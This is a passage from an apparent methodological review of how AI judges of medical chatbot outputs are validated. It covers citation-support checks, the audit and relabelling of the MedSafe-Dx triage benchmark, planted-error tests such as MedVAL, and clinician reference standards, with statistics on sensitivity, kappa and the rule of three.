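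A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the database used to check it. Suppose a judge flags exactly the 17 pairs that Lexicomp rates as major in the anticoagulant study. Its sensitivity is 100% against Lexicomp but at most 26% (17 of 65) against Micromedex. A developer who tries several databases and reports the best result could make a judge look much better than it is. To prevent this, the tester should choose the database and the severity threshold before running the judge, and report both along with the date of the search. Repeating the check with a second database shows how much the result depends on the choice of database. Using only pairs on which several databases agree makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves fewer pairs to test.

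### Whether a cited paper supports a claim

Many medical chatbots cite papers, which gives the tester another source to check. The tester needs to establish whether each paper exists, is about the right subject, and supports the claim.

Checking only that a cited paper exists is nearly useless, because the paper may be about something else. Ahmed and colleagues told three models to cite a PubMed identifier (a paper's number in the main index of medical papers) for every clinical claim about six neuromuscular diseases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, cited 577 different papers, of which 94% existed but only 15.3% were about neuromuscular disease. The rest of the real papers came from unrelated fields.

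The researchers then tested whether AI judges could assess how verifiable an answer is. GPT-4.1 answered 36 clinical questions in three ways: from memory, with guideline texts and abstracts in its prompt, and with a database that links each fact to a paper. Only the third method produced citations that a reader could look up. Three judges (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. In a second round, each judge also received a report on a PubMed search for the citations.

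| How GPT-4.1 produced the answers | Verifiability score without the report | Score with the report |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| With source texts | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| With the linked database | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Without the report, the judges gave high scores to answers that had practically no usable citations, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. With the report, alpha rose to 0.89. The judges seem to have rewarded answers that sounded well sourced. The experiment supports this explanation better than the study's conclusion that judges cannot detect fabricated citations without outside data, because most of the low-quality answers had no identifiers to fabricate. The judges were also small or old models, and stronger ones may do better.

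The second round shows that judges can use a lookup result they are given, but the report had already done most of the checking. It is also unclear whether the report brought the judges closer to clinicians. On 72 answers, the rank correlation between the judges' verifiability scores and those of two neurologists was 0.30 without the report and 0.25 with it. In another analysis, which used fewer answers and a different pair of neurologists, the correlation was 0.73 when the judges had the report.

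Showing that a relevant paper supports the claim is harder still. Ahmed and colleagues report "99% claim-support agreement" for their own system, based on 200 pairs of claims and abstracts, but this figure includes every claim that the abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims and neither supported nor contradicted another 46%. GPT-4.1 assigned these labels and had also written the answers, so the check was not independent of the system under test.

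MedProbeBench provides better evidence that a judge can do this task when it has the paper's text. Three senior medical experts labelled 200 claim-reference pairs as supported or not supported, and the kappa between their majority vote and GPT-4.1's verdicts was 0.79. The experts' majority agreed with 87.3% of GPT-4.1's "supported" verdicts, and GPT-4.1 identified 85.6% of the pairs that the majority labelled supported.

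The paper is inconsistent about what GPT-4.1 was checking. In the main text, the test is whether the claim and the reference concern the same or a closely related topic. The prompt in the appendix requires the reference to support the claim as evidence, and mere overlap in topic doesn't count. The experts' labels fit this stricter definition. Anyone who reuses the method should use the appendix prompt, since a paper on the right disease can easily fail to support a claim about its treatment.

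An answer can also have a high rate of supported citations and still leave out much of the relevant content. In texts by Baichuan-M3-Plus, 97.1% of the claims with a traceable reference passed the MedProbeBench check, but the texts contained only 28.3% of the claims in the WHO chapters.

### Correct facts and the individual patient

Even a perfect database of medical facts cannot determine whether an answer is safe for a particular patient. A guideline would confirm that amoxicillin is a standard treatment for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, but amoxicillin is a form of penicillin, so it is the wrong drug for a patient with a penicillin allergy. A lookup can also make an acceptable answer look dangerous. In the study by Shareef and colleagues, all three databases rated apixaban with aspirin as a major interaction, but all three recommended monitoring the patient instead of avoiding the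 combination. A judge may therefore be right to pass an answer that recommends both drugs with proper monitoring, even though a simple lookup would count the pass as a missed danger.

Checking against the patient's record, as VeriFact does, solves part of this problem. But a clinician's note does more than repeat what the patient said, so strict matching can label sound medical reasoning as an error.

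Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured this effect at the company Augnito. A language model turned 100 physician-patient conversations into SOAP notes, a standard format that records the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. One AI judge flagged anything the conversation did not explicitly state. A second judge accepted medical synonyms and reasonable inferences, and could consult standard medical vocabularies and lists of drug names. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% with the strict judge and 9.1% with the second, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

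The strict judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". It also rejected a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease because the physician had never named it, even though the symptoms, daily ibuprofen and test for *H. pylori* all suggested it. If a developer used such strict labels as the reference standard, good judges would score poorly. For example, a judge that flagged exactly the same claims as the human annotators would have a measured sensitivity of only about 30% (10.4 / 35.2), assuming the strict labels included all of those claims.

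The similar rates of 9.1% and 10.4% don't show that the second judge flagged the right claims, because the study doesn't report how often it agreed with the annotators on individual claims. The judge was also instructed to call a claim a hallucination only when no other verdict fit, which would lower the rate whether or not the accepted claims were sound. In the study's sample note, a patient who says he smoked for about fifteen years is recorded as having a "15 pack-year history", which implies a pack a day. The note also gives his age as 54, which nobody mentions in the conversation. Neither detail appears in the study's table of example verdicts. Both are specific enough to mislead a later reader, and a rule that accepts reasonable inferences could easily let them through.

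A specialist's recorded answer takes the individual patient into account, so it avoids some of these problems. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, used 40 electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a physician sent a written question and a specialist replied after reading the patient's chart. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and three physicians decided by majority vote that 20 of its answers agreed with the specialist's and 20 did not.

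The researchers tried to automate this comparison in two ways. One method split each AI answer into about 25 claims and checked each claim against the specialist's reply. The other had a judge compare the two replies as a whole. Claim checking reached a kappa of 0.40 with the physicians' majority, while the best whole-answer judge, DeepSeek R1, reached 0.75. With only 40 cases, the confidence intervals overlap (0.12 to 0.65 and 0.47 to 0.90), but all the whole-answer judges did better than claim checking.

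Low coverage is one likely reason. The specialist's reply supported 41.0% of the claims in the AI answers, did not support 10.1% and did not address the other 48.9%. Even if the specialists were always right and the 10.1% were all wrong, anywhere from 41% to 90% of the claims could be correct. The specialists may also have made mistakes, and the researchers warn against assuming that their replies represent the best possible care. A kappa of 0.75 therefore shows that the judge can recognise agreement with a specialist, but not that it can recognise a safe answer.

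The other likely reason is that claim checking gave every claim the same weight. The physicians said that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided a case. An answer with 24 correct claims and one dangerous dose is 96% accurate by this method. A tester who checks claims one at a time should decide in advance which kinds of claim could harm a patient, and report the conflicts on those separately.

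## A proxy label audited in the MedSafe-Dx triage benchmark

When a proxy supplies every label in a test, its errors affect every score. This happened with MedSafe-Dx, a benchmark from Cortico, a Canadian clinical software company. The benchmark gives a language model a summary of a synthetic patient and scores whether the model escalates, meaning it sends the patient for more than routine care, such as a chest X-ray or a same-day referral. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) describes an audit of the original labels and an attempt to repair them.

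The automated checker in MedSafe-Dx is a fixed rule that compares the model's decision with the label. *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (Van Oyen, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid the subjectivity of AI judges. The rule always gives the same verdict on the same decision, but that verdict is wrong whenever the label is wrong. Van Oyen, Cortico's chief executive, discloses that the company sells intake software that does this kind of triage.

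### One severity grade per condition

The patients come from *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a public dataset for research on systems that ask about symptoms and suggest a diagnosis. It covers 49 conditions and grades the severity of each from 1 (most severe) to 5. A program called DXA generates a list of possible diagnoses for each patient.

In the first version of MedSafe-Dx, a patient needed escalation if any of the top three diagnoses on that list had a grade of 1 or 2. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)*, 62% of the 250 patients met this criterion. The leading diagnosis had one of these grades for 80 of them, while for another 76 only the second or third diagnosis did.

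The benchmark software released with *MedSafe-Dx (v0)* (Van Oyen and Mirza-Haq, 2026) includes a tool that turns a model's answers into a transcript for doctors to review. When Cortico's clinical advisers read model answers to the 250 cases, they noticed that many of the answers marked as failures looked clinically reasonable.

In September 2026, the press was still reporting scores based on the old labels. Techcouver's *Cortico Launches Benchmark to Test Clinical AI Safety* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 had the highest safety pass rate of 11 models, at 97.6%, but escalated 71% of routine cases. The article correctly noted that the labels came from severity ratings and not from practising clinicians, but it didn't indicate how many labels might be wrong.

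### The audit of 150 cases

Later that month, Cortico audited a set of 150 cases. Two AI reviewers read each patient's summary without seeing the true condition or the benchmark's label, and classified the case as escalation, routine care or uncertain. The benchmark's creators settled the 28 disagreements between the reviewers and checked the medical sources cited. The resulting reference labels were escalation for 110 patients, routine care for 32 and uncertain for 8.

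The benchmark's labels agreed with the reference on 105 of the 142 decided cases, or 74%. Labeling every patient to be sent on would have done better, agreeing on 110 cases, or 77%.

Cortico also compared the reference with the scores of seven models. The heaviest penalty is 7 points, for failing to escalate a serious case, while the penalty for escalating a benign case is 1 point. Only 89 of the 156 heaviest penalties (57.1%) were justified according to the reference. The models also gave 325 answers that were unsafe according to the reference, and the benchmark passed or did not score 140 of them (43.1%). The clinical advisers had spotted the unjustified penalties by looking at marked failures. The unsafe answers that the benchmark missed were not among those failures, so finding them required a review of all the cases.

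The wrong labels affected some models more than others. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the stronger models, received nine of the heaviest penalties. According to the reference, only one of these was justified, and only 22 of the model's 135 penalty points were for unsafe answers. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so label errors account for a larger share of its penalties. A benchmark with faulty labels may therefore identify a very weak model but be of little use for choosing between two good ones.

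The 37 disagreements between the benchmark and the reference had five causes.

| Cause | Disagreements | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One severity grade per condition | 25 | Anaemia has a benign grade even when the patient may be bleeding |
| Dangers that DXA listed without supporting symptoms | 5 | A serious condition appears on the list although the patient has none of its main symptoms |
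| Errors in converting the data to text | 3 | Jaundice appears in the summary as a "yellow skin lesion" |
| Conditions that nobody could name from the summary | 2 | Chagas disease, with no mention of exposure to it |
| Genuine ambiguity | 2 | |

One of the audited patients had anaemia, took a blood thinner and reported black stools. Black stools can indicate bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, which a blood thinner makes more dangerous. DDXPlus grades anaemia as mild, so the patient had a benign label. Under that label, escalating the case for suspected bleeding counted as an error, while recommending routine care counted as correct.

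DXA could cause the opposite error. One patient with laryngitis had no airway symptoms, but the case was labeled dangerous because DXA had listed epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway. When an adult patient in the dataset has none of a serious condition's five hallmark symptoms, that condition is the true diagnosis in only 0.07% of cases, but DXA may still give it a probability of 10% or more.

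AI models wrote the reference, so the 74% figure depends on their judgement. Readers can check the main fault without relying on the models, because DDXPlus gives every patient with anaemia the same grade, and a guideline on gastrointestinal bleeding shows why that is wrong for a patient with black stools.

### Labels that depend on the patient

Cortico replaced the old labels with rules based on each patient's symptoms and history. Each case is now labeled serious, benign or set aside, and the benchmark scores only the first two groups. A rule may change a label only if it can be applied automatically to the DDXPlus data and is documented with the reason DDXPlus is wrong and a source that supports the change. Cortico sets aside cases that don't meet these requirements.

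The rule for black stools cites guidance from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England. The rule classifies the anaemia patient's case as serious, and a model now has to name a suitable danger, such as bleeding in the upper gut, for full credit. The case of an anaemic patient who feels faint but reports no bleeding is set aside, because the right decision depends on a blood count missing from the summary.

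Four AI reviewers then read the sources behind the rules. This led Cortico to narrow eight of the 24 rules and change the citations for four more. One rule had treated chest pain in patients 65 or over as serious, but under the scoring system it cited, age alone leaves a patient in the range for discharge.

Of the 150 audited cases, 124 were decided and remained in the benchmark, and the new labels matched the reference in 123 of them. Cortico had designed the rules on those same cases, so it treats this figure as optimistic. For a fairer test, it froze the rules and wrote down six pass criteria before drawing 250 cases that nobody had read. Two AI reviewers again judged the cases without seeing the labels.

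| Criterion | Required | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that agree with the reference | 90% | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| Serious cases that the reference also escalates, lowest group | 92% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Benign cases that the reference also keeps routine (same criterion) | 85% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Agreement on each rule with at least five cases, lowest rule | 80% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Agreement between the two reviewers (kappa) | 0.6 | 0.552 | 0.700 |
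| Heaviest penalties that the reference upholds | 75% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| Penalty points for answers that the reference calls unsafe | 65% | 65.2% | 74.7% |

Round 1 failed three criteria, mostly because of patients with a benign condition whose only serious diagnosis came from DXA. The rules classified these cases as serious, but the reference labeled 8 of the 20 routine, such as a young adult with chronic anxiety, a panic attack and no risk factors for heart disease. Cortico set the whole group aside rather than fit a new rule to 20 cases, and repeated the test on 250 new cases.

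Round 2 passed five of the six criteria, with 196 of 203 labels (96.6%) matching the reference. It failed the criterion for individual rules because of a rule about possible pregnancy, which Cortico then removed. Most of the increase from 92.3% in round 1 did not come from better labels, since leaving the difficult group out of round 1 would have raised its agreement to 96.0%. The gain over the original labels is much more convincing. Escalating every patient would have matched the reference on only about 70% of the decided cases in round 2.

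Cortico also ran a useful check that needs no reviewers. It scored a simple statistical program that used only how often each symptom occurs with each condition in DDXPlus. On the 150 audited cases, the program scored higher than every language model, which suggests that a system could score well by relying on the dataset's quirks. In the main run, on 900 new cases, the program scored 12.8 out of 100, below 18 of the 20 models. The first sample was small, so the program's high score on it may have been partly luck.

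### A reference written by the ranked models

The 96.6% measures how often the labels match a reference written by two of the models that MedSafe-Dx ranks. Claude Fable 5.1, which came second, cited a source for each clinical claim, and GPT-6 Astra, which came fourth, answered from memory. Claude Opus 5.5, which came first, helped Cortico draft the rules and settle the disagreements in the audit. This risks incorporation bias, because the models under test helped make the labels.

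In the two validation rounds, Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the reviewers and also settled the cases on which they disagreed or were uncertain. The reference was therefore its own verdict whether or not the reviewers agreed, so the 96.6% mostly measures how often the rules agree with a single model. Cortico says the next round will use an adjudicator that is not in the ranking.

Some features of the design limit the problem. The reviewers did not see the labels, and the final labels come from fixed rules with published sources, so the labels do not simply repeat the reviewers' opinions. For example, the benchmark counted GPT-6 Astra as missing 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers. Cortico also checked the reviewers' citations in indexes of medical papers or on the guidelines' pages, although finding a paper in an index doesn't show that it supports the claim.

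The bias, if there is one, matters most at the top of the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in making the benchmark, came fifth with 68.5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 10.5 points, so even a small advantage from shared judgement could have changed the order. The three helpers may instead have scored well simply because they are among the strongest models, which would be a good reason to choose them. Neither explanation can be ruled out from the scores. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* marks the three models with an asterisk. The bias could hardly explain why Llama 3.1 8B, at the bottom, missed 49% of the serious cases.

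### The cases that were set aside

The new rules set aside 26,526 of the 109,938 adult patients in the DDXPlus test data (24%), and these cases are harder than the rest. In the audit, the reference judged 27.0% of the models' answers unsafe on the cases set aside, compared with 14.8% on those that stayed. For the two strongest models, unsafe answers were two to four times as common on the cases set aside. If the audit's rates held for all the adult patients, about 18% of answers would be unsafe overall, but the benchmark would count only the cases where the rate is 14.8%.

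Most of the excluded patients seem to need escalation. Of the 46 cases that the rules set aside in round 2, the reference escalated 82.6%. Across both rounds, it escalated 11 of 12 patients with a new HIV infection, but Cortico still excludes the whole condition because it found no trigger in the data that it could support with a source. A hospital using the scores to choose a triage model would therefore learn little about how the models handle some of the patients for whom the choice matters most.

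Setting a case aside is better than scoring it with a wrong label, but a benchmark can also keep the case and accept more than one answer. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced a study of ChatGPT Health that did this for borderline cases. One patient had no current symptoms but had had two brief neurological episodes within a week, possible warning signs of a stroke. The study accepted either seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or going to an emergency department. This approach keeps difficult cases in the test and still counts clearly unsafe advice as an error, but someone has to decide how wide the acceptable range should be.

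### Questions that need clinicians

Cortico sent its new ratings to two clinical advisers on 27 September 2026, and their review was still in progress when the company released the new version on 1 October. Neither the leaderboard nor Van Oyen's 13 October article includes a result. When one is published, readers should check whether the advisers judged the patients before seeing the ratings, since people who see a verdict first tend to accept it. Both advisers work with the company, so outside clinicians would be more independent.

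Clinicians could also show how much doctors disagree about a patient, which the AI reviewers may understate. In round 2, the AI reviewers' kappa was 0.88 on cases where both reached a decision. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently someone needs care, no model matched the spread of physicians' judgements on ambiguous cases, and the models' answers were more concentrated. So two models can agree on a patient even when doctors would disagree.

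The penalties also need a clinical judgement. Cortico based the 7-to-1 ratio on the rates of missed and unnecessary escalation that triage systems tolerate. It calls the ratio provisional because it doesn't measure harm to patients. A clinic with few appointments might reasonably choose a lower ratio than an emergency department.

The most useful cases for clinicians to read first may be those where nearly every model's answer differs from the label. In the main run, 18 of the 20 models escalated at least 15 of the 18 benign patients with localised oedema, a form of swelling, and 12 models escalated at least 17 of the 18 with bronchitis. These two conditions could account for up to half of Claude Opus 5.5's 72 unnecessary escalations. None of the seven labels that the reference disputed in round 2 involved either condition, even though both models that wrote the reference escalated most of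 the oedema patients when they took the test. Asking clinicians whether they would escalate these patients would show whether the benchmark is still penalising good answers or nearly all the leading models are making the same mistake.

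## Testing a judge with planted errors

A tester who inserts an error into a correct text knows the right verdict in advance, without relying on a database, a severity grade or another model. For example, the tester could change a discharge summary so that it tells a patient to take methotrexate once a day instead of once a week, which is a dangerous overdose. If the judge passes the altered summary, it has missed a serious error.

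### Building the test

The tester starts with texts that clinicians accept as sound, plants one error in a copy of each, and gives the judge both versions separately and in random order. The altered copies are used to measure the judge's sensitivity, and the originals, called controls, are used to measure its specificity.

The planted errors should resemble ones that the chatbot or note-writing tool has made or could plausibly make, such as a changed dose, a dropped allergy or a reversed negation ("no chest pain" becomes "chest pain"). Evaluators should count how many errors of each type the judge catches. It also helps to include some harmless changes, which the judge should not flag.

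Severity grades need written definitions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of consultation notes with one planted error per pair. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set. An outside clinician then applied the rubric to 12 findings from a related study. Nine of the grades matched exactly, and the other three were one grade off.

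A clinician who has not seen the judge's verdicts should confirm that the original note is sound and that the planted error matters, because either assumption can be wrong. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from public datasets with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If a tester used such notes as controls, some of the judge's apparent false alarms would be correct. Planting an error can also fail. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 failed a check by a panel of models, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

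Someone should also read the altered texts, especially if a model wrote them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit had silently cut off one model's texts. This created a false effect that four further checks, including larger samples and a replication, made look more convincing, and only reading the texts revealed the cause.

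### Counting false alarms

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on error-free controls. Fox and colleagues ran a judge on 300 texts from MEDEC, a dataset in which physicians have labelled medical errors. The judge flagged 87.8% of the texts with errors but also 52.8% of those without. Adding an instruction to check for completeness raised these figures to 96.8% and 72.9%. The instruction made the judge flag more texts but did not make it better at telling the two kinds apart. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, both versions detected the same share of the texts with errors, about half.

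Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show how ranking models by F1 can mislead someone choosing a model. Many studies use F1, which combines the share of faults flagged with the share of flags that are correct. They tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, in English, Chinese and Japanese. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest rates of getting both notes in a pair right, at about 5%. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, flagged 94% of faulty notes and 93% of sound ones across all the sets. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model tested, got both notes right in 42.3% of the English pairs.

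Zhang and Beheshti stress that 13 of the 15 models fell below 25%, the rate that coin flips would produce. This comparison is too harsh. A judge tends to give two nearly identical notes the same verdict, so even one with some skill can get both right less often than independent coin flips would. It is fairer to subtract the pairs that the judge gets backwards:

share with both right − share with both wrong = sensitivity + specificity − 1

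A judge with no skill gets both notes in a pair right as often as it gets both wrong, so the difference between the two rates is 0. Qwen 3 4B got both notes right in only 17% of pairs, but its average sensitivity (83.5%) and specificity (27.8%) imply that it got both wrong in only about 6%. It therefore has a little skill, though it raises far too many false alarms to be useful. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference is close to 0.

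Checking whether the judge points to the planted fault is worthwhile but doesn't replace the controls. On the same English set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair, it cited the faulty sentence in the altered note about 70% of the time. In those cases, it found the right place but also objected to the correct version.

### MedVAL

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, used planted errors to train judges as well as to test them. Their method, MedVAL, needs no physician labels for training. It starts with a clean text, such as a summary of a radiology report, and GPT-4o writes a second version with a fault of a chosen severity, δ. The four levels are 0 (no meaningful fault), 0.33 (low risk), 0.67 (moderate risk) and 1 (high risk). GPT-4o then rates both versions on the same scale. If it rates the clean version a and the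 altered version b, the pair scores

1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

A pair scores 1 when the ratings match the instructions exactly. The researchers trained the judges on the 1,131 of 2,000 pairs that scored at least 0.9.

By this formula, if GPT-4o plants a moderate-risk fault and then finds no fault in either version, the pair scores 0.85 and is discarded. This removes faults that GPT-4o failed to insert properly, but also serious faults that it inserted and could not recognise. The judge is not trained on those, so it may make the same errors as GPT-4o.

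The test set is better evidence, because physicians labelled it. Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, ranging from answering questions about medicines to translating hospital summaries into Spanish. A model had written each output under one of the four severity instructions, chosen at random. The researchers did not tell the physicians about the planted errors. The physicians judged 36.7% of the outputs to carry no risk, although only about 25% were meant to be free of meaningful faults. They therefore found no risk in at least about 16% of the outputs that were meant to have such faults, and an answer key based on the instructions would have mislabelled them.

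Training raised the average F1 on the safe/unsafe decision from 66.2% to 82.8% across five models. Most of this gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 15.3% to 80.9%. Excluding that model, the average rose from 78.9% to 83.3%. GPT-4o's score fell from 85.8% to 84.9%, although it improved at assigning the four risk levels.

The published sensitivity and specificity also seem to be reversed. The paper defines sensitivity as the share of unsafe outputs caught. For the untrained Llama 3.2 3B, it gives a sensitivity of 8.6%, a specificity of 96.0% and an accuracy of 47.4%. The physicians graded 44.4% of outputs unsafe, so these figures imply an accuracy of 57.2%. Swapping sensitivity and specificity gives 47.4%, and the other models' results fit the same pattern. We have swapped them in the table.

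| Judge | Unsafe outputs caught, before and after training | Safe outputs passed, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.0% → 56.0% | 8.6% → 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1% → 78.6% | 67.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.3% → 75.2% | 85.8% → 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.7% → 83.1% | 78.4% → 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.1% → 90.6% | 83.5% → 79.2% |

On this reading, training helped four of the five judges catch more unsafe outputs. Llama 3.2 3B caught fewer, even though its F1 rose the most. It had flagged nearly everything before training, and afterward it missed 44% of the unsafe outputs.

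The study's claim that GPT-4o is statistically no worse than a single physician is based on the 90 outputs that several physicians graded. The test errors came from the same four instructions as the training errors, so the judges may partly have learned to recognise the style of those errors. MEDEC's errors have a different origin, so it is a fairer test of whether the judges can detect errors of other kinds. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MEDEC from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%, so at least some of the skill carried over.

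### Altered answers and altered concepts

*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 35 "adversarial questions", in which the errors were planted in the answers. ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers to questions from the website of the CDC, the US public health agency, with errors about pathogens, treatments, diagnostic methods or risk factors. Five open-weight judges had to recognise that each answer contradicted the scientific consensus. The only answer that fooled them linked Kyasanur Forest disease, a tick-borne infection, to unpasteurised milk, which does spread several better-known diseases.

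This result covers only one of the study's eight criteria. On real chatbot answers, the same judges matched the clinicians' labels 98% of the time on average for scientific consensus, but 70% for the extent of possible harm, with a range of 41% to 91%. Diekmann and colleagues also warn that their real data contained few seriously bad answers, so high agreement on that data doesn't show that a judge would catch one.

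Another result seems much more worrying. In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on unaltered medical concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. The figures come from *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026), in which a model played patients with known medical histories. The judge and two annotators, one of them a nurse, checked whether the simulated patient had expressed each concept correctly. To make the task harder, the researchers replaced 292 concepts with near misses, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension". They searched standard medical vocabularies for 20 terms similar to each concept and filtered out any that were merely broader or narrower versions of the original.

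The review's account differs from the original study, where the 0.78 covers all 1,786 concepts, including the altered ones. More importantly, the two annotators' agreement with each other fell almost as far, from 0.73 to 0.30. The altered concepts were hard for people too, presumably because a patient who mentions slightly high blood pressure could mean either condition.

Kappa is also a poor measure for a set that contains only planted errors. A judge that flagged all 292 errors would have a kappa of 0 with any annotator who missed some, and so would a judge that flagged none. Reporting the share of planted errors the judge flags, along with its false alarms on unaltered concepts, would be more informative.

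### What a perfect score allows

A judge that catches all 100 planted faults may still miss some of the next 100. If its true miss rate for faults of that kind is p, the chance of no misses among n independent faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If a judge catches all 100 planted errors, the rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on its miss rate. Calculating the limit requires the full binomial formula if the judge misses any.

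| Misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 of 100 | 4.7% |
| 2 of 100 | 6.2% |

The study by Diekmann and colleagues had one miss among 35, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 13%. Splitting the faults into types weakens the evidence for each type. If a judge catches all 20 faults of each of five types, its miss rate for any one type could still be as high as 14%. Planting 100 faults in ten notes also provides less evidence than planting them in 100 notes, because faults in the same note are not fully independent.

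The same rule applies to the controls. If a judge flags none of 100 sound texts, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%, which would mean 27 false alarms among the 900 safe answers in the 1,000-answer example. Flags may also be less reliable in use than in the test, where usually half the texts are faulty. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, then 90% of flags are correct in such a test, but only 50% are correct when 10% of answers are unsafe.

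### Natural errors and omissions

The 3% limit applies only to errors like the planted ones. If all 40 misses in the 1,000-answer example involve drug interactions and the tester plants only wrong doses, the judge could still catch every planted error.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because the edit can leave odd wording or an obvious contradiction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and all of them did worse on real errors than on contradictions that a model had inserted. In medicine, Fox and colleagues found that their best simple judge ranked the sound version above the faulty one in 94% of their own pairs with added or altered content, but in only 83% of MEDEC pairs. MEDEC provides no transcript to check against, which may explain part of the gap. They also found that flagging thresholds set on their planted errors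 did not carry over to real notes from commercial products. A tester should therefore include some errors that clinicians have found in real outputs.

A model can plant only errors that it can identify as errors, so a test that relies on model-written errors omits dangers that both the model and the judge would miss. Clinicians and incident reports are therefore better sources of errors to plant.

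Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of notes. The judges ranked the correct note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the other note had added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact, where chance is 50%. On single notes, the best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Listing the facts in the transcript, then checking each one against the note, worked better. One form of this method caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 36.9% with 6.2%.

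Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells AI evaluation. They ran the simple judges with reasoning switched off, so current models may do better with it on. Better prompts might also help with some errors. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on MEDEC from automatically optimised prompts. But MEDEC contains no omissions, and the same optimisation technique did not make omissions reliably detectable when Fox and colleagues tried it with reasoning off.

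Even a thorough omission test covers only facts that someone thought to remove. A chatbot may recommend ibuprofen without asking about kidney disease, and if nobody on the team thought of that question, the planted errors won't include its omission. Clinicians reading real answers might notice the gap, but they miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or wrong statements.

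## Collecting clinician labels that can serve as a reference standard

A physician who catches only a quarter to a third of planted errors is a poor standard for testing a judge. Several clinicians together can provide a better standard, but its quality depends on who they are, what question they answer and how the tester combines their verdicts.

### Eight clinicians against one standard

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge's score can depend on the choice of clinician. Three senior cardiologists separately classified the risk of the patients in 30 fictional outpatient notes as low-to-moderate, high or very high under European guidelines. They disagreed on three patients and settled those by discussion. Eight other clinicians (three family doctors, three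 internists and two cardiologists) then classified the same patients.

The researchers measured each clinician's agreement with the committee using a weighted kappa, which penalises an error of two categories more than an error of one. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and was 0.52 for all eight clinicians pooled. Because kappa is the same whichever rater serves as the standard, a judge that matched the committee on every patient would score 0.93 against one of these clinicians and 0.15 against another.

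With only 30 patients, some of that spread is chance, and no clinician confused the lowest category with the highest. Still, most of the disagreement probably reflects error, because the guidelines give a formula and cut-offs for most patients. The researchers applied the formula in a spreadsheet, using details that language models had extracted from the notes. The resulting categories agreed with the committee's at a kappa of 0.85 to 0.90. The researchers also cite surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly use such calculators.

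The study's researchers had expected half of the 30 patients to be at low-to-moderate risk, but the committee put only 5 in that category. At least 10 patients therefore ended up in a higher category than planned, and a developer who had used the planned categories as labels would have mislabeled at least a third of the patients.

### Defining the verdict

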